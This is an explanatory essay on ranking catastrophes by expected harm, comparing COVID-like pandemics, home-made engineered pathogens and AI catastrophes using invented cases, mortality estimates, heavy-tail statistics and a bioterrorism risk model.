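# Weighing the severity of a catastrophe against its probability: engineered pathogens, COVID-19 and AI

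## What does it mean to weigh the size of a disaster against its chance?

Disasters differ in how likely they are and in how much harm they do. Anyone deciding which to prioritise, such as a health ministry, an insurer or a charity, needs a way to combine the two. This is hardest for technological disasters that have never happened. One common argument compares another pandemic like COVID-19 with a home-made pathogen, a hypothetical airborne disease agent that one person or a small group produces outside any state programme. The argument is that the home-made pathogen is less likely but deserves more concern because it could kill far more people. Some people apply the same reasoning to a catastrophe in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems, misused or out of control, cause mass death or a permanent loss of human control.

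80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, develops the argument in its guide *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*. It grants that societies have recovered from pandemics that killed half their people, but thinks that biotechnology may soon allow a pandemic that kills more than half of humanity. It guesses that AI is a somewhat more pressing problem still. Similarly, the bioethicist Tess Johnson judges in *For the Good of the Globe* (2024) that even the roughly 15 million excess deaths of 2020–2021 are not very significant compared with the biological catastrophes that may yet come.

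Even if the home-made pathogen is less likely and could be far worse, the conclusion doesn't follow, because it depends on how much less likely the pathogen is and how much worse it could be.

### Expected harm, with three invented cases

Probability here means the chance that an event of a stated kind happens in a given year. Severity means how much harm the event does if it happens, and deaths are the main measure. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm, in expected deaths per year. Where an event could turn out in several ways, one multiplies for each outcome and adds the results:

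expected harm = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + …

where p is the probability of an outcome and s its severity. Engineers use the same sum. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of a university textbook, has it as an often-used definition of risk, with the answer in euros per year where the damage is financial.

The following numbers are invented. They are round figures for showing how the arithmetic works, and nobody should read them as estimates.

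| Invented case | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a COVID-like pandemic | 2% | 20 million | 400,000 |
| B: a home-made pathogen | 0.01% | 1 billion | 100,000 |
| C: an AI catastrophe that kills everyone | 0.01% | 8 billion | 800,000 |

On these figures, the AI catastrophe ranks first, the ordinary pandemic second and the home-made pathogen last. The argument from severity therefore succeeds for AI but fails for the pathogen, although both events have the same tiny chance. The pathogen (case B) is 50 times as severe as the ordinary pandemic (case A) but only 1/200 as likely.

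An expected death toll is an average that does not match the toll in any actual year. Under case A's numbers, no such pandemic begins in 98 years out of 100, and one that kills 20 million people begins in each of the other two, which averages to 400,000 deaths a year. This counts all of a pandemic's deaths in the year it begins, even if they occur over several years. The average is harder to interpret for case C, because the event can happen only once.

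How likely would the home-made pathogen have to be to match the ordinary pandemic? Dividing case A's expected harm by case B's severity gives the answer:

400,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.0004, or 0.04% a year

This is the break-even probability, at which a worse but rarer event has the same expected harm as a milder, more likely one. For case B it is 1 in 2,500 a year, four times the chance in the table. For case C, compared with case A, it is 1 in 20,000 a year (0.005%), half the chance in the table.

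The break-even is useful because it shows which disagreements matter. Two people who put the yearly chance of a billion-death home-made pathogen at 0.01% and 0.03% don't need to settle their disagreement, since both figures are below the break-even and case A still ranks higher. If one says 0.01% and the other 0.1%, they disagree about the ranking. Real estimates for home-made pathogens rely heavily on expert judgement, so we should expect disagreements that affect the ranking.

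### Risk as three questions

Expected harm combines probability and damage into one number, which Kaplan and Garrick (1981) objected to in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, published in the first issue of *Risk Analysis*. They wrote that analysing a risk means answering three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each scenario forms a triplet with its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole list of triplets. They found the phrase "probability times consequence" misleading and preferred "probability and consequence". A rare, terrible event can have the same product as a common, mild one, and they thought the two were clearly different. A disease certain to kill exactly 400,000 people every year would have the same expected harm as case A in the invented example, but a government would plan for the two quite differently.

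Their alternative is a curve, made by sorting the scenarios by severity and adding up the probabilities from the worst one backwards. It gives the chance of a disaster at least as large as each size. If the three invented cases never occur together, the yearly chance of losing all 8 billion people is 0.01%. The chance of losing at least 1 billion is 0.02%, because cases B and C both qualify, and the chance of losing at least 20 million is 2.02%. Expected harm is the mean of this curve, in this example 1.3 million deaths a year. The mean does not show that more than 60% of that total comes from a single event with a chance of 1 in 10,000. Kaplan and Garrick added that even a curve is not enough, because it takes a family of curves to show how unsure the analyst is about the curve itself.

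Expected harm is still useful, because a ranking needs a single number for each item and the mean is the natural one to try first. But ranking by the mean gives a death the same weight whether it comes alone or with a billion others. People who give extra weight to large disasters reject that assumption, and they can go back to the list of triplets and rank the cases differently.

The list can be added up only if its scenarios do not overlap, as Kaplan and Garrick noted, and cases B and C easily could. 80,000 Hours points out that AI progress may be raising the risk of biological catastrophe, and that an AI system out of human control could itself use a pathogen as a weapon. Including such an event in both cases would count the same deaths twice. The list must also leave room for scenarios nobody has thought of. Critics of an American study of reactor safety had complained that any list of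 scenarios is finite while the possibilities are not. Kaplan and Garrick replied that one can add an "other" category and ask what probability the evidence supports for it. They added that the same gap affects every option, so it cannot by itself favour one over another.

*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024), which applies the triplets to deliberate biological attacks, treats probability and severity as dependent on each other: a plan that aims at more harm may be less likely to succeed, and a more alarming outbreak may provoke a stronger public-health response and so kill fewer people than it otherwise would. An easy mistake in the argument from severity is to multiply the death toll of the worst imaginable home-made pathogen by the chance of an epidemic from any home-made pathogen. The 0.01% in case B has to be the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a billion people.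 If it were instead the chance of an epidemic of any size from such a source, and one in ten of those epidemics killed a billion people while the rest killed 10 million each, expected harm would be about 10,900 deaths a year, roughly a ninth of the 100,000 in the table.

A catastrophe can also do harm other than killing people. Kaplan and Garrick allowed for several kinds of damage, such as loss of life and property, to be measured separately. The table above counts only deaths, so an AI catastrophe in which nobody died but humanity permanently lost control of its future would wrongly score zero.

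Kaplan and Garrick's distinction between frequency and probability helps explain what a 0.01% chance can mean for something that has never happened. A frequency is the measurable result of repeated trials. A probability, in their usage, is a degree of belief, a number that expresses how confident someone is given what they know. They set the scale with a basket of 1,000 well-mixed, numbered coupons. If someone is as confident of an event as of drawing a number no higher than 632, they give it a probability of 0.632. Likewise, giving case B a yearly chance of 0.01% means being as confident of it as of drawing one particular coupon from a basket of 10,000. This definition makes it legitimate to put a number on a one-off event, but the number may still be inaccurate, and two people with different information can reasonably give different ones.

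### COVID-19 as the point of comparison

A fair comparison between COVID-19 and a home-made pathogen uses the yearly chance of such a pathogen and the yearly chance of *another* pandemic like COVID-19. The second figure has to come from the longer record of epidemics, and case A's 2% is only a stand-in for it. Comparing COVID-19's death toll with the pathogen's possible toll considers severity alone, so the pathogen looks far worse because its toll isn't discounted for being unlikely. It is also a mistake to conclude that COVID-19 must matter more because it was real and the pathogen is hypothetical, since we can infer little from its having happened about how often such pandemics occur.

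The severity of the COVID-19 pandemic has been measured, though the result depends on what one counts. The lowest figure is the roughly 7.0 million deaths that governments reported to the World Health Organization (WHO) from 2020 to 2023. According to the notes to WHO's online dashboard *COVID-19 deaths*, this count covers only confirmed cases. Countries differed in how they tested and reported, and some have since stopped reporting or report less often.

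Statisticians have two ways to work around the gaps. One is to estimate how many people the virus itself killed, whether or not they were tested. *COVID-19 Drops Out Of World’s Top 10 Causes Of Death* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the newest WHO estimates of this kind, published on 2 October 2026, put direct deaths at 5.3 million in 2020 and 9.4 million in 2021, which makes COVID-19 the world's leading cause of death in 2021. By 2023 the figure had fallen to 0.9 million. The Global Burden of Disease Study, a separate statistical project, has very similar yearly figures. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* gives 2.36 million deaths for 2022, the year missing from the figures above, and 18.0 million for 2020 to 2023.

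The other method is to count excess deaths, meaning all deaths above the number expected from past trends. This includes people who died because hospitals were full or care broke down, as well as those who died of the virus. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths for 2020–2023, about three times the reported count. Johnson's figure of 15 million is an earlier WHO estimate of excess deaths in the first two years only.

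| What the figure counts | Period | Deaths | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths reported to WHO | 2020–2023 | 7.0 million | WHO |
| Estimated direct deaths | 2020–2021 | 14.7 million | Anderson |
| Estimated COVID-19 deaths | 2020–2023 | 18.0 million (range 17.2–18.7 million) | *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* |
| Excess deaths from all causes | 2020–2023 | 22.1 million | WHO |

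The estimates are less consistent towards the end of the period. For 2023, WHO estimates 3.3 million excess deaths, about nine additional deaths for every reported one, and attributes the gap largely to missed diagnoses as testing declined. But if the virus directly killed only 0.9 million people that year, as the October estimates indicate, missed diagnoses cannot explain most of the gap. The two figures were produced separately, so the mismatch may be due to differences in method. It is a reason to treat 22 million as a good but imprecise approximation of the pandemic's full toll.

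Case A's 20 million deaths fall between the two four-year estimates. With the reported count of 7 million deaths and the same 2% yearly chance, case A's expected harm falls from 400,000 to 140,000 deaths a year. The break-even probability for the home-made pathogen then falls from 0.04% to 0.014%, close to the 0.01% in the table. A comparison also has to use the same kind of count on both sides. If the pathogen's billion deaths include those caused by the collapse of hospitals and food supplies, they should be compared with COVID-19's excess deaths. If they come from infection alone, they should be compared with the estimates of direct deaths.

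### Yearly chances and long-run chances

Forecasters often give the chance of a catastrophe by the end of the century, and such a figure looks far larger than a yearly one for the same danger. To convert a yearly chance p into the chance of at least one event in n years, one works out the chance of getting through every year safely and subtracts it from one:

long-run chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an event has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the chance of getting through 75 years without one is 0.999 to the power of 75, or about 0.928. The chance of at least one event is about 7%. Multiplying 0.1% by 75 gives 7.5%, which is close enough for most purposes. This shortcut fails for more likely events. For Case A, with a 2% chance each year, it gives an impossible 150%, while the correct answer is about 78%. Over the same 75 years, the chance is roughly 0.75% each for Cases B and C, and about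 3% for the break-even chance of 0.04% a year.

Careless readers can get the ranking wrong by mixing the two kinds of figure. Johnson cites estimates of up to a 1 in 1,000 chance that an artificial pandemic makes humanity extinct within the next century, which is about 1 in 100,000 a year. 80,000 Hours cites a forecasting tournament in which the median forecasts for a biological catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100 ran from about 1% to 3%. Put 3% next to case A's 2% and the catastrophe seems the likelier of the two. Spread evenly over 75 years, though, the tournament's range comes to between 0.013% and 0.04% a year, so the catastrophe is at least 50 times rarer than case A. (The forecasts concern biological catastrophes in general, so they are no estimate for a home-made pathogen.)

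Spreading a catastrophe's chance evenly over the years assumes that the risk stays constant. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk from engineered pathogens, meaning any disease agents that people deliberately alter or build, is almost certainly growing as the technology spreads. If so, an even spread overstates the danger this year and understates it for the later decades. A frequent event can also happen more than once. Over 75 years, case A's expected harm is 75 × 400,000, or 30 million deaths. Multiplying the 78% chance of *at least one* pandemic by 20 million deaths gives under 16 million, because it counts only the first pandemic.

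### The size of a problem and what to do about it

Expected harm measures how big a problem is. Someone deciding how to spend money also needs to know how much of the problem a given sum would remove. Suppose three programmes cost the same, again with invented effects. The first lowers the chance of case A by 5% of its present value and so prevents 20,000 expected deaths a year. The second lowers case B's chance by 30% and prevents 30,000. The third lowers case C's by 1% and prevents 8,000. Case B, the home-made pathogen, is the smallest of the three problems but now the best use of the money, while case C, the AI catastrophe, is the largest problem but the worst use. Different invented effects could reverse this order.

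80,000 Hours judges problems on scale, neglectedness and solvability. Scale corresponds roughly to expected harm, though the organisation gives special weight to human extinction. Neglectedness is how little money and effort already goes to a problem, which matters because the first people to work on something can pick the most useful tasks. Solvability is whether good options exist. 80,000 Hours rates AI as the likelier cause of an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) and as the more neglected field. Biosecurity does better on solvability, because it has established sciences behind it and several concrete measures that experts agree would help, while AI safety researchers still disagree about basic approaches. The organisation also concedes that the AI risk is more speculative, since everyone knows from experience that pandemics can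 kill on a large scale. It concludes that catastrophic pandemics are somewhat less pressing than AI, but probably not massively so.

Large problems can stay neglected for reasons unrelated to their size. Johnson describes protection against biological catastrophe as a global public good because every country benefits from it, including those that pay nothing. Each government therefore has an incentive to leave the cost to others, which is a reason to expect underspending even where the expected harm is well understood.

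Finally, the same money can sometimes protect against both cases. 80,000 Hours favours stockpiling reusable respirators, which protect the wearer against an airborne disease whatever its origin, and cites a Blueprint Biosecurity estimate that covering the world's essential workers would cost about $50 billion over 20 years. If such a stockpile cut the deaths in both invented pandemics by a tenth, it would prevent 40,000 expected deaths a year from case A and 10,000 from case B. Most of the benefit would come from the likelier, milder event, even if a government had bought the respirators because it feared the worse one.

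## How many people could a pandemic kill, and how much do the rarest ones matter?

The invented cases gave each pandemic a ready-made death toll: 20 million for the ordinary pandemic (case A) and 1 billion for the home-made pathogen (case B). A toll like these is the product of three numbers:

deaths = population × share of people infected × share of the infected who die

The last of the three is the disease's fatality rate. In a world of 8 billion people, a disease that infects half of them and kills 0.5% of those infected causes 20 million deaths (case A). If it infects just as many people but kills 25% of them, it causes 1 billion deaths (case B).

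| Pandemic | Share infected | Fatality | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 50% | 0.5% | 20 million |
| Case B | 50% | 25% | 1 billion |
| Case B with a strong response | 5% | 25% | 100 million |
| Case B with a very strong response | 1% | 25% | 20 million |

The last two rows show how much a response can reduce deaths. If people avoid each other, wear masks and stop travelling, so that only 5% catch the disease, case B kills 100 million. If only 1% catch it, case B kills no more people than case A. At 100 million deaths, case B's break-even probability rises from 0.04% a year to 0.4%. Calling a pathogen "a billion-death event" therefore assumes something about how people will respond.

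A tenfold cut in infections is large but not absurd. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) cites modelling which suggests that COVID-19 would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries if it had spread unchecked. COVID-19's measured toll already reflects the response to it, so comparing it with the toll of a home-made pathogen that nobody responds to makes the pathogen look worse than it should.

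The formula counts only direct deaths, those from the infection itself. If case B's billion deaths disrupted food, water and medical care so badly that one in twenty of the 7 billion survivors also died, that would add 350 million deaths.

### Could the toll run to billions?

The writer and technology investor Rob Reid argues that the world was lucky with COVID-19, because it could have been far deadlier. He cites a WHO estimate that the virus killed between 0.5% and 1% of the people it infected, and says there was no biological reason for the rate to be that low. Two earlier, related coronaviruses killed about 10% and more than a third of the people they infected, but neither spread widely. Reid asks his audience to imagine an engineered disease that spreads easily and kills about half of those who catch it. If half the world caught such a disease, about 2 billion people would die.

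Reid then considers deaths that the formula leaves out. COVID-19 never shut down the power, the water supply or the internet. But he argues that if a disease killed half the people who caught it, the people who run power plants, deliver food and care for the sick might well stay at home. The power and the internet would then fail, and shops would sell out with nobody to restock them. Reid says he can't picture civilisation surviving this.

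He is right that we can't infer how deadly the next disease will be from COVID-19's fatality rate. But one of his own examples counts partly against him, because the severity of the illness helped to contain it. As he tells it, people with the 10% disease became so obviously ill, so quickly, that doctors could identify and isolate them before it spread very far. His argument about essential services also doesn't estimate how many workers would stay away or how many absences a power grid could withstand, and no modern society has lived through an epidemic from which we could estimate either number.

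Professional modellers are also unsure how many people the largest pandemics would kill. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulate pandemics using assumptions about how governments and the public respond, and they warn that these may not hold for the very largest. A massive pandemic might provoke a response so intense, such as mass quarantine, that fewer people would die than they estimate. Or it might cause total societal collapse and kill vastly more. Staying at home could lead to either outcome, because it lowers the share of people infected but also leaves power plants without workers. Much would depend on whether essential workers could do their jobs safely, which the respirator stockpile favoured by 80,000 Hours is meant to make possible.

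In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) list reasons to doubt that any disease could kill everyone. It would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance, and evade detection, cures and other countermeasures. Evolution may also help, because there is often a trade-off between how deadly a disease is and how well it spreads. We can add that frightened people keep their distance from others whether or not a government tells them to.

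Of these limits, remote populations and genetic resistance mainly protect against extinction and would do much less to prevent a billion deaths. Case B already leaves half the world uninfected, so its death toll would be the same even if every isolated community escaped infection. Behaviour and medicine could do more, cutting a billion deaths to 100 million, because they can protect people everywhere.

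An engineered pathogen might escape some of the limits. The trade-off between lethality and spread results from natural selection, and a designer need not preserve it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that the worst level of each trait occurs in some existing disease, though no disease combines them all, and they think biotechnology might allow a combination. Existing vaccines and drugs might also fail against an engineered agent, at least until researchers developed new ones. Distance and human behaviour are harder to overcome because they aren't properties of the pathogen. Natural selection would also resume once the pathogen was spreading, and it might make the disease milder, though perhaps too slowly to help.

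Natural pandemics have killed very large shares of humanity. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, compiled death tolls for 72 epidemics since 429 BC. They estimate that the Black Death killed 137.5 million people, or 35% of a world population of about 392 million. Their middle estimate for the sixth-century Plague of Justinian is 62.5 million deaths, or 29% of the world population, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie give 25 million, a little over a tenth. Case B would kill 12.5% of people alive today. On these figures, only one or two natural pandemics in about 2,500 years have exceeded that share, and they came long before modern medicine. Some smaller populations have lost even larger shares. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite Native American peoples who lost 86% to 98% of their population to European diseases against which they had no immunity.

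### The yearly chance of another COVID-19

The 2% in case A is a stand-in for the real yearly chance. Two research groups have estimated that chance using different methods, and both results are close to 2%.

Marani and colleagues used a record of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They stopped there because vaccines and effective treatments cut short many later epidemics, which would have obscured how diseases spread without intervention. For the 182 epidemics with a known duration and death toll, they calculated the *intensity*, or deaths per year as a share of world population. They fitted a curve to the intensities and combined it with the number of new epidemics a year. They found that, at the rate of new epidemics seen from 2000 to 2019, an epidemic at least as intense as COVID-19 should occur about once in 59 years, a 1.7% chance each year.

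Marani and colleagues based the 59 years on the recent rate of new outbreaks alone. Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought*, a university summary of the study, wrongly attributes it to a predicted threefold rise in new outbreaks. Marani and colleagues' 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in one's lifetime is also easy to misread, because it refers to a pandemic with eight times as many deaths, which they expect once in 209 years. The chance of one with COVID-19's actual death toll is 1.7% a year, or about 82% over the 100 years they take as a lifetime.

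The 59-year figure also depends on an early death count. Marani and colleagues used the 3.5 million deaths reported in the first 72 weeks, or 2.5 million a year. WHO later estimated 22.1 million excess deaths over four years, or 5.5 million a year, about 2.2 times as many. On Marani and colleagues' curve, that higher rate makes COVID-19 closer to a once-in-a-century event, with a chance of about 1% a year.

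Madhav and colleagues simulated future pandemics instead of fitting a curve to past ones. They ran 100,000 simulations of the next year, in which influenza viruses and new coronaviruses emerge and spread around a model world with realistic travel, health systems and countermeasures. They put the chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 at 2–3% a year, both in a November 2023 working paper and in the later book version. They describe their estimates as a lower bound, partly because they left out many diseases and did not model deliberate or accidental releases.

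Their figure of 2–3% a year for a pandemic "as deadly as COVID-19" fits COVID-19's full toll much better than the 6.5 million deaths reported by the end of 2022, which they cite when introducing it. Their tables give a 4.5% chance a year of more than 8 million deaths, while 2–3% corresponds to very roughly 20 to 35 million. For case A's 20 million deaths or more, the tables imply about 3% a year.

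A much cruder method gives a similar answer. *Global health 2050*, a report on premature death that draws on the same simulations, counts at least four influenza pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks between the 1918 influenza and COVID-19, all far less deadly than COVID-19. Leaving aside the slow HIV pandemic, the 1918 influenza and COVID-19 are then the only two pandemics of COVID-19's size or worse in a little over a century, which implies a chance of about 2% a year. Two events are a tiny sample, and starting the count with one of them pushes the estimate up.

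A range of 1–3% a year seems fair for case A. The expected harm is then 200,000 to 600,000 deaths a year, and the break-even probability for a home-made pathogen that kills a billion people is 0.02% to 0.06%. Both groups warn that the chance may rise as people disturb more wildlife habitats and come into closer contact with animal diseases.

Case A counts only pandemics that kill 20 million people, but natural ones can be much larger. Madhav and colleagues estimate a 0.6% chance per year of at least 100 million deaths. Pandemics of these kinds kill an average of 2.5 million people a year across all their simulated years, six times case A's expected harm. If the home-made pathogen has to match the expected harm of natural pandemics as a whole, instead of another COVID-19, its break-even probability is 0.25% a year, or 1 in 400.

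### Why the rarest events can dominate an average

The 1.4% of simulated epidemics that kill more than 50 million people cause 68% of those 2.5 million deaths. About half of the simulated epidemics kill only 120 people on average. Statisticians call this pattern a heavy tail, meaning that very large events are rare but still common enough to strongly affect the average.

Suppose, for illustration, that every outbreak kills at least one person, and that the chance of it killing at least x people is x to the power −0.5, or 1 divided by the square root of x. One outbreak in 10 then kills at least 100 people, one in 100 kills at least 10,000, and one in 1,000 kills at least a million. The world has only about 8 billion people, so any outbreak that would exceed 8 billion deaths under this rule counts as 8 billion.

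To get the average toll, one adds up the chance of reaching each successive death, which is the area under the curve:

average = 1 + ∫ x^(−0.5) dx, from 1 to N = 2√N − 1

With N at 8 billion, the average is about 179,000 deaths per outbreak. Outbreaks that kill fewer than a million people contribute 999 of those deaths. The rest, about 99%, come from the one outbreak in 1,000 that kills more than a million.

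If the power is −1.5 instead, only one outbreak in a billion kills more than a million people, and the average toll drops to 3. Outbreaks that large account for about 0.1% of that average. A planner who believed the first rule would spend almost everything on preventing the largest outbreaks, while one who believed the second could nearly ignore them.

The reason is that the two rules differ in how quickly outbreaks become rarer as they get larger. Under the first rule, outbreaks at least ten times as large are about 3 times as rare but kill ten times as many people, so each tenfold step in size adds about three times as much to the average as the step before. Under the second rule, they are about 32 times as rare, so each step adds about a third as much as the one before. The dividing line is a power of −1, where each step adds the same amount. The *exponent* is the power without its minus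 sign, and a smaller exponent means a heavier tail.

| Exponent | Outbreaks that kill over a million | Average deaths per outbreak | Share of expected deaths from those outbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 179,000 | 99% |
| 0.71 | 1 in 18,000 | 2,600 | 95% |
| 1 | 1 in a million | 24 | 42% |
| 1.5 | 1 in a billion | 3 | 0.1% |

Someone unsure of the exponent can't just use the midpoint of the possible values, because that can greatly understate the average toll. If a forecaster thinks exponents of 0.5 and 1.5 are equally likely, the average toll is about 89,000 deaths, half the figure for 0.5, and nearly all of it still comes from the largest outbreaks. The midpoint, an exponent of 1, would give 24 deaths.

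### What the historical record can pin down

Cirillo and Taleb conclude from their 72 epidemics that pandemic deaths have an extremely heavy tail. Their tail parameter of 1.62 corresponds to an exponent of about 0.62, and any exponent of 1 or less would make the average death toll infinite if there were no limit on deaths. They therefore adjusted their method so that no pandemic could kill more than the world's 7.7 billion people. For pandemics with more than 200,000 deaths, their adjusted average is 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million from averaging the recorded tolls. They argue that the historical average is too low because the record is too short to contain the worst possible events.

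Their estimate of the exponent is based on the 25 epidemics above that threshold, which are 35% of the total. The standard error of the tail parameter is 0.52. Two standard errors either side give exponents from about 0.4 to 1.7, a range that covers nearly everything in the table above. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that more data could bring the exponent above 1, though they say pandemics would still be extremely erratic. The exponent stayed below 1 when they randomly changed every death toll by up to 20%, and also when, in a separate test, they deleted up to seven events at a time.

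The physicist Álvaro Corral reanalysed the same data and wasn't convinced. The longer of his two replies, *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020), points out that deleting events at random cannot correct for events that were never in the list. The list contains only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but about one every two years after 2000. Medieval epidemics were surely not that rare, and chroniclers were more likely to record the huge ones. Missing small epidemics make the large ones look more common than they were. The list is also out of date, because it gives COVID-19 133,500 deaths, the toll in April 2020, which puts it below the threshold. With today's estimates it would be one of the six largest.

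Corral's reply, *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), shows that the fitted exponent depends on the minimum death toll used to select epidemics. It is 0.34 for all epidemics above about 33,000 deaths and grows as that threshold rises. He finds that a log-normal distribution fits at least as well. In this distribution, the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, so the tail gradually thins and the average is finite. A power law like the ones in the worked example fits as well as the log-normal only for the 21 largest epidemics.

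This dispute matters less for priorities than it seems to. A rough calculation with Corral's fitted log-normal, capped at 8 billion deaths, still puts about 99% of expected deaths in epidemics that kill more than a million people. Around 85% come from epidemics that kill more than 100 million, and the record contains only one of those. Under both curves, then, the largest pandemics account for most of the expected deaths, and both estimates depend on a range of death tolls for which there is almost no evidence.

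Other analyses also find that the largest events account for most expected deaths. Grilo (2024), in *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, calculates that 94% of expected epidemic deaths, measured as a share of world population, come from events that kill at least 0.1% of humanity, or 8 million people today. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks*, a critique of the case for more pandemic spending, shows how much such averages can depend on a single event. One widely cited estimate puts average deaths from outbreaks of animal origin at 3.3 million a year, almost ten times what it would be without the 1918 influenza. The critics object that this pandemic happened over a century ago, before antibiotics, which is a good reason to doubt that an identical virus would kill as many people now. But leaving 1918 out altogether would also be a mistake, because it would treat the largest pandemic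 of the period as irrelevant to estimating the next one.

Published estimates diverge sharply for pandemics larger than any on record. Marani and colleagues find an exponent of 0.71, using many more epidemics than Cirillo and Taleb did. Their exponent describes deaths per year, however, not total deaths. In an earlier conference abstract on the same research, they extended the curve to a pandemic that kills most of humanity and estimated that one would occur more than once every 12,000 years. That is at least 0.008% a year from natural diseases alone, close to case B's 0.01%. But the most intense pandemic in their data, the 1918 influenza, killed 0.57% of the world's people per year. A pandemic that killed half of humanity in a year would be almost 90 times as intense, and there are no observations between the two to test whether the curve keeps its shape.

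Simulations by Madhav and colleagues suggest that the tail of pandemic deaths is heavy up to roughly 100 million and then thins quickly. The yearly chance of a pandemic falls sevenfold between 10 million and 100 million deaths, equivalent to a power-law exponent of about 0.85. It falls fivefold between 110 million and 220 million, an exponent of about 2.3. A natural pandemic that killed a billion people would therefore be extremely unlikely. This result depends on assumptions about how diseases spread and how people respond, which the researchers trust least for the largest events.

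There is good evidence that pandemics worse than COVID-19 account for most of the expected deaths from natural disease. That evidence doesn't establish how often a natural pandemic would kill a billion people, and estimates of that frequency are either extrapolations or results of a model's assumptions.

### Can records of attacks be extended to pandemics?

Natural epidemics are an imperfect guide to a home-made pathogen, so some analysts look at past attacks instead. The worked example uses an exponent of 0.5, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie take from earlier research on terrorism with biological and chemical weapons. For wars, they use 0.41, based on 97 wars between 1820 and 1997. As one step in a rough estimate of extinction risk, they extend both power laws to events that kill more than 5 billion people, a method they call "naive power law extrapolation".

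Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a 2015 review that lists 24 biological crimes and 42 incidents of bioterrorism over several decades. The crimes killed one person in total, and of the terrorist incidents, only the 2001 letter attacks in the United States killed anyone, with five deaths. An event with 5 billion deaths would be a billion times larger than those attacks. The data used to estimate the exponent include attacks with more than 1,000 casualties, but they cover chemical as well as biological attacks and count the injured as casualties.

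A power law can be extended only if the same process produces events of every size, and attacks and epidemics grow differently. Harming more people with a chemical weapon takes more material or more attacks, whereas a contagious disease spreads without further help from the attacker. If each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, the outbreak dies out, but if they infect more than one, it can reach much of the world. Death tolls might therefore cluster at the two extremes, with many failures and a few very large epidemics, instead of following a power law. Extrapolating from the attack data could then overstate or understate the probability of a pandemic.

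The historical record also reflects what past attackers were able to do. Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that their historical models leave out what they consider the main source of future risk, technology that makes advanced biological weapons available to many more people. Better vaccines and disease surveillance could reduce that risk.

For a home-made pathogen, estimating the steps separately makes more sense than borrowing an exponent from either record. This means asking how likely the pathogen is to start an epidemic, what share of people it would infect, and what share of those would die, given a realistic response. The estimates would still be uncertain, but people could see which step they disagreed about, whereas a single exponent would hide this.

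## How likely is an epidemic started with a home-made pathogen?

Nobody has ever caused an epidemic with a home-made pathogen, so there is no frequency to measure. The closest evidence comes from smaller biological attacks. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, cites a count of nine deaths from bioterrorism between 1970 and 2019. Five of them were from the 2001 letter attacks, the deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group. The report also uses a database that lists 48 attempts by individuals to obtain a biological weapon. Ten of these attempts succeeded, but none of the ten people started an epidemic.

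Fifty years without an epidemic from a home-made pathogen is good evidence against a high yearly probability, but it gives almost no help in choosing between two low ones. If the probability had been 10% a year, the chance of fifty years without such an epidemic would have been about 1 in 200. At 1% a year it would have been 61%, and at 0.15% a year it would have been 93%.

Jeff Kaufman, who works on reducing the risk from engineered pandemics, thinks past attacks are a poor guide to the risk. In *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* he argues that the world is on course for a future in which a small group's attack could kill everyone, though he concedes that this is a strong claim. His reason is that causing a catastrophic pandemic takes less knowledge, talent and money each year. He expects this to change who would attempt it as well as how many could succeed.

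Records of deliberate outbreaks may also be incomplete, because a disease spread on purpose can look like a natural outbreak. The Transformer article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* recounts a British commander's plot in 1763 to infect Native Americans. About a hundred people died in the Ohio Country that year, but it is unclear how many died because of the plot and how many died in other outbreaks.

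Other people think the record is informative because it reflects what attackers want. Most terrorists are not trying to kill as many people as possible, and bombs and guns are easier to use. A contagious disease would also reach the attackers' own supporters. COVID-19 showed how much damage a virus can do, which could have changed terrorists' minds, but a contributor to CTC Sentinel (2022), a counter-terrorism journal published at West Point, judged that the pandemic had improved some terrorists' biological capabilities modestly at most.

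The two sides disagree about whether so few biological attacks are on record mainly because few people have been able to carry one out or because few people want to. Technology could give more people the ability within years, but that would matter much less if the main reason is that few want to.

### Righetti's six numbers

Righetti's model keeps ability and motive apart. It covers individuals and groups of up to five people who act without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, which closely matches the meaning of "home-made" used here. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. To estimate yearly deaths, he multiplies six numbers:

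people of a given type × share able to do the laboratory work × share not stopped × share who would try in a given year × chance that the outbreak takes off × deaths if it does

He estimates the first four separately for three groups: people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else. In each group, he counts only people who could afford the equipment.

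| Righetti's central values, without further AI help | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People of this type | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to do the laboratory work | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of those not stopped | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Share who would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Expected attacks per year (product) | 0.0060 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |

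(Righetti's summary tables label the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but his working shows that it is the share who would get through.)

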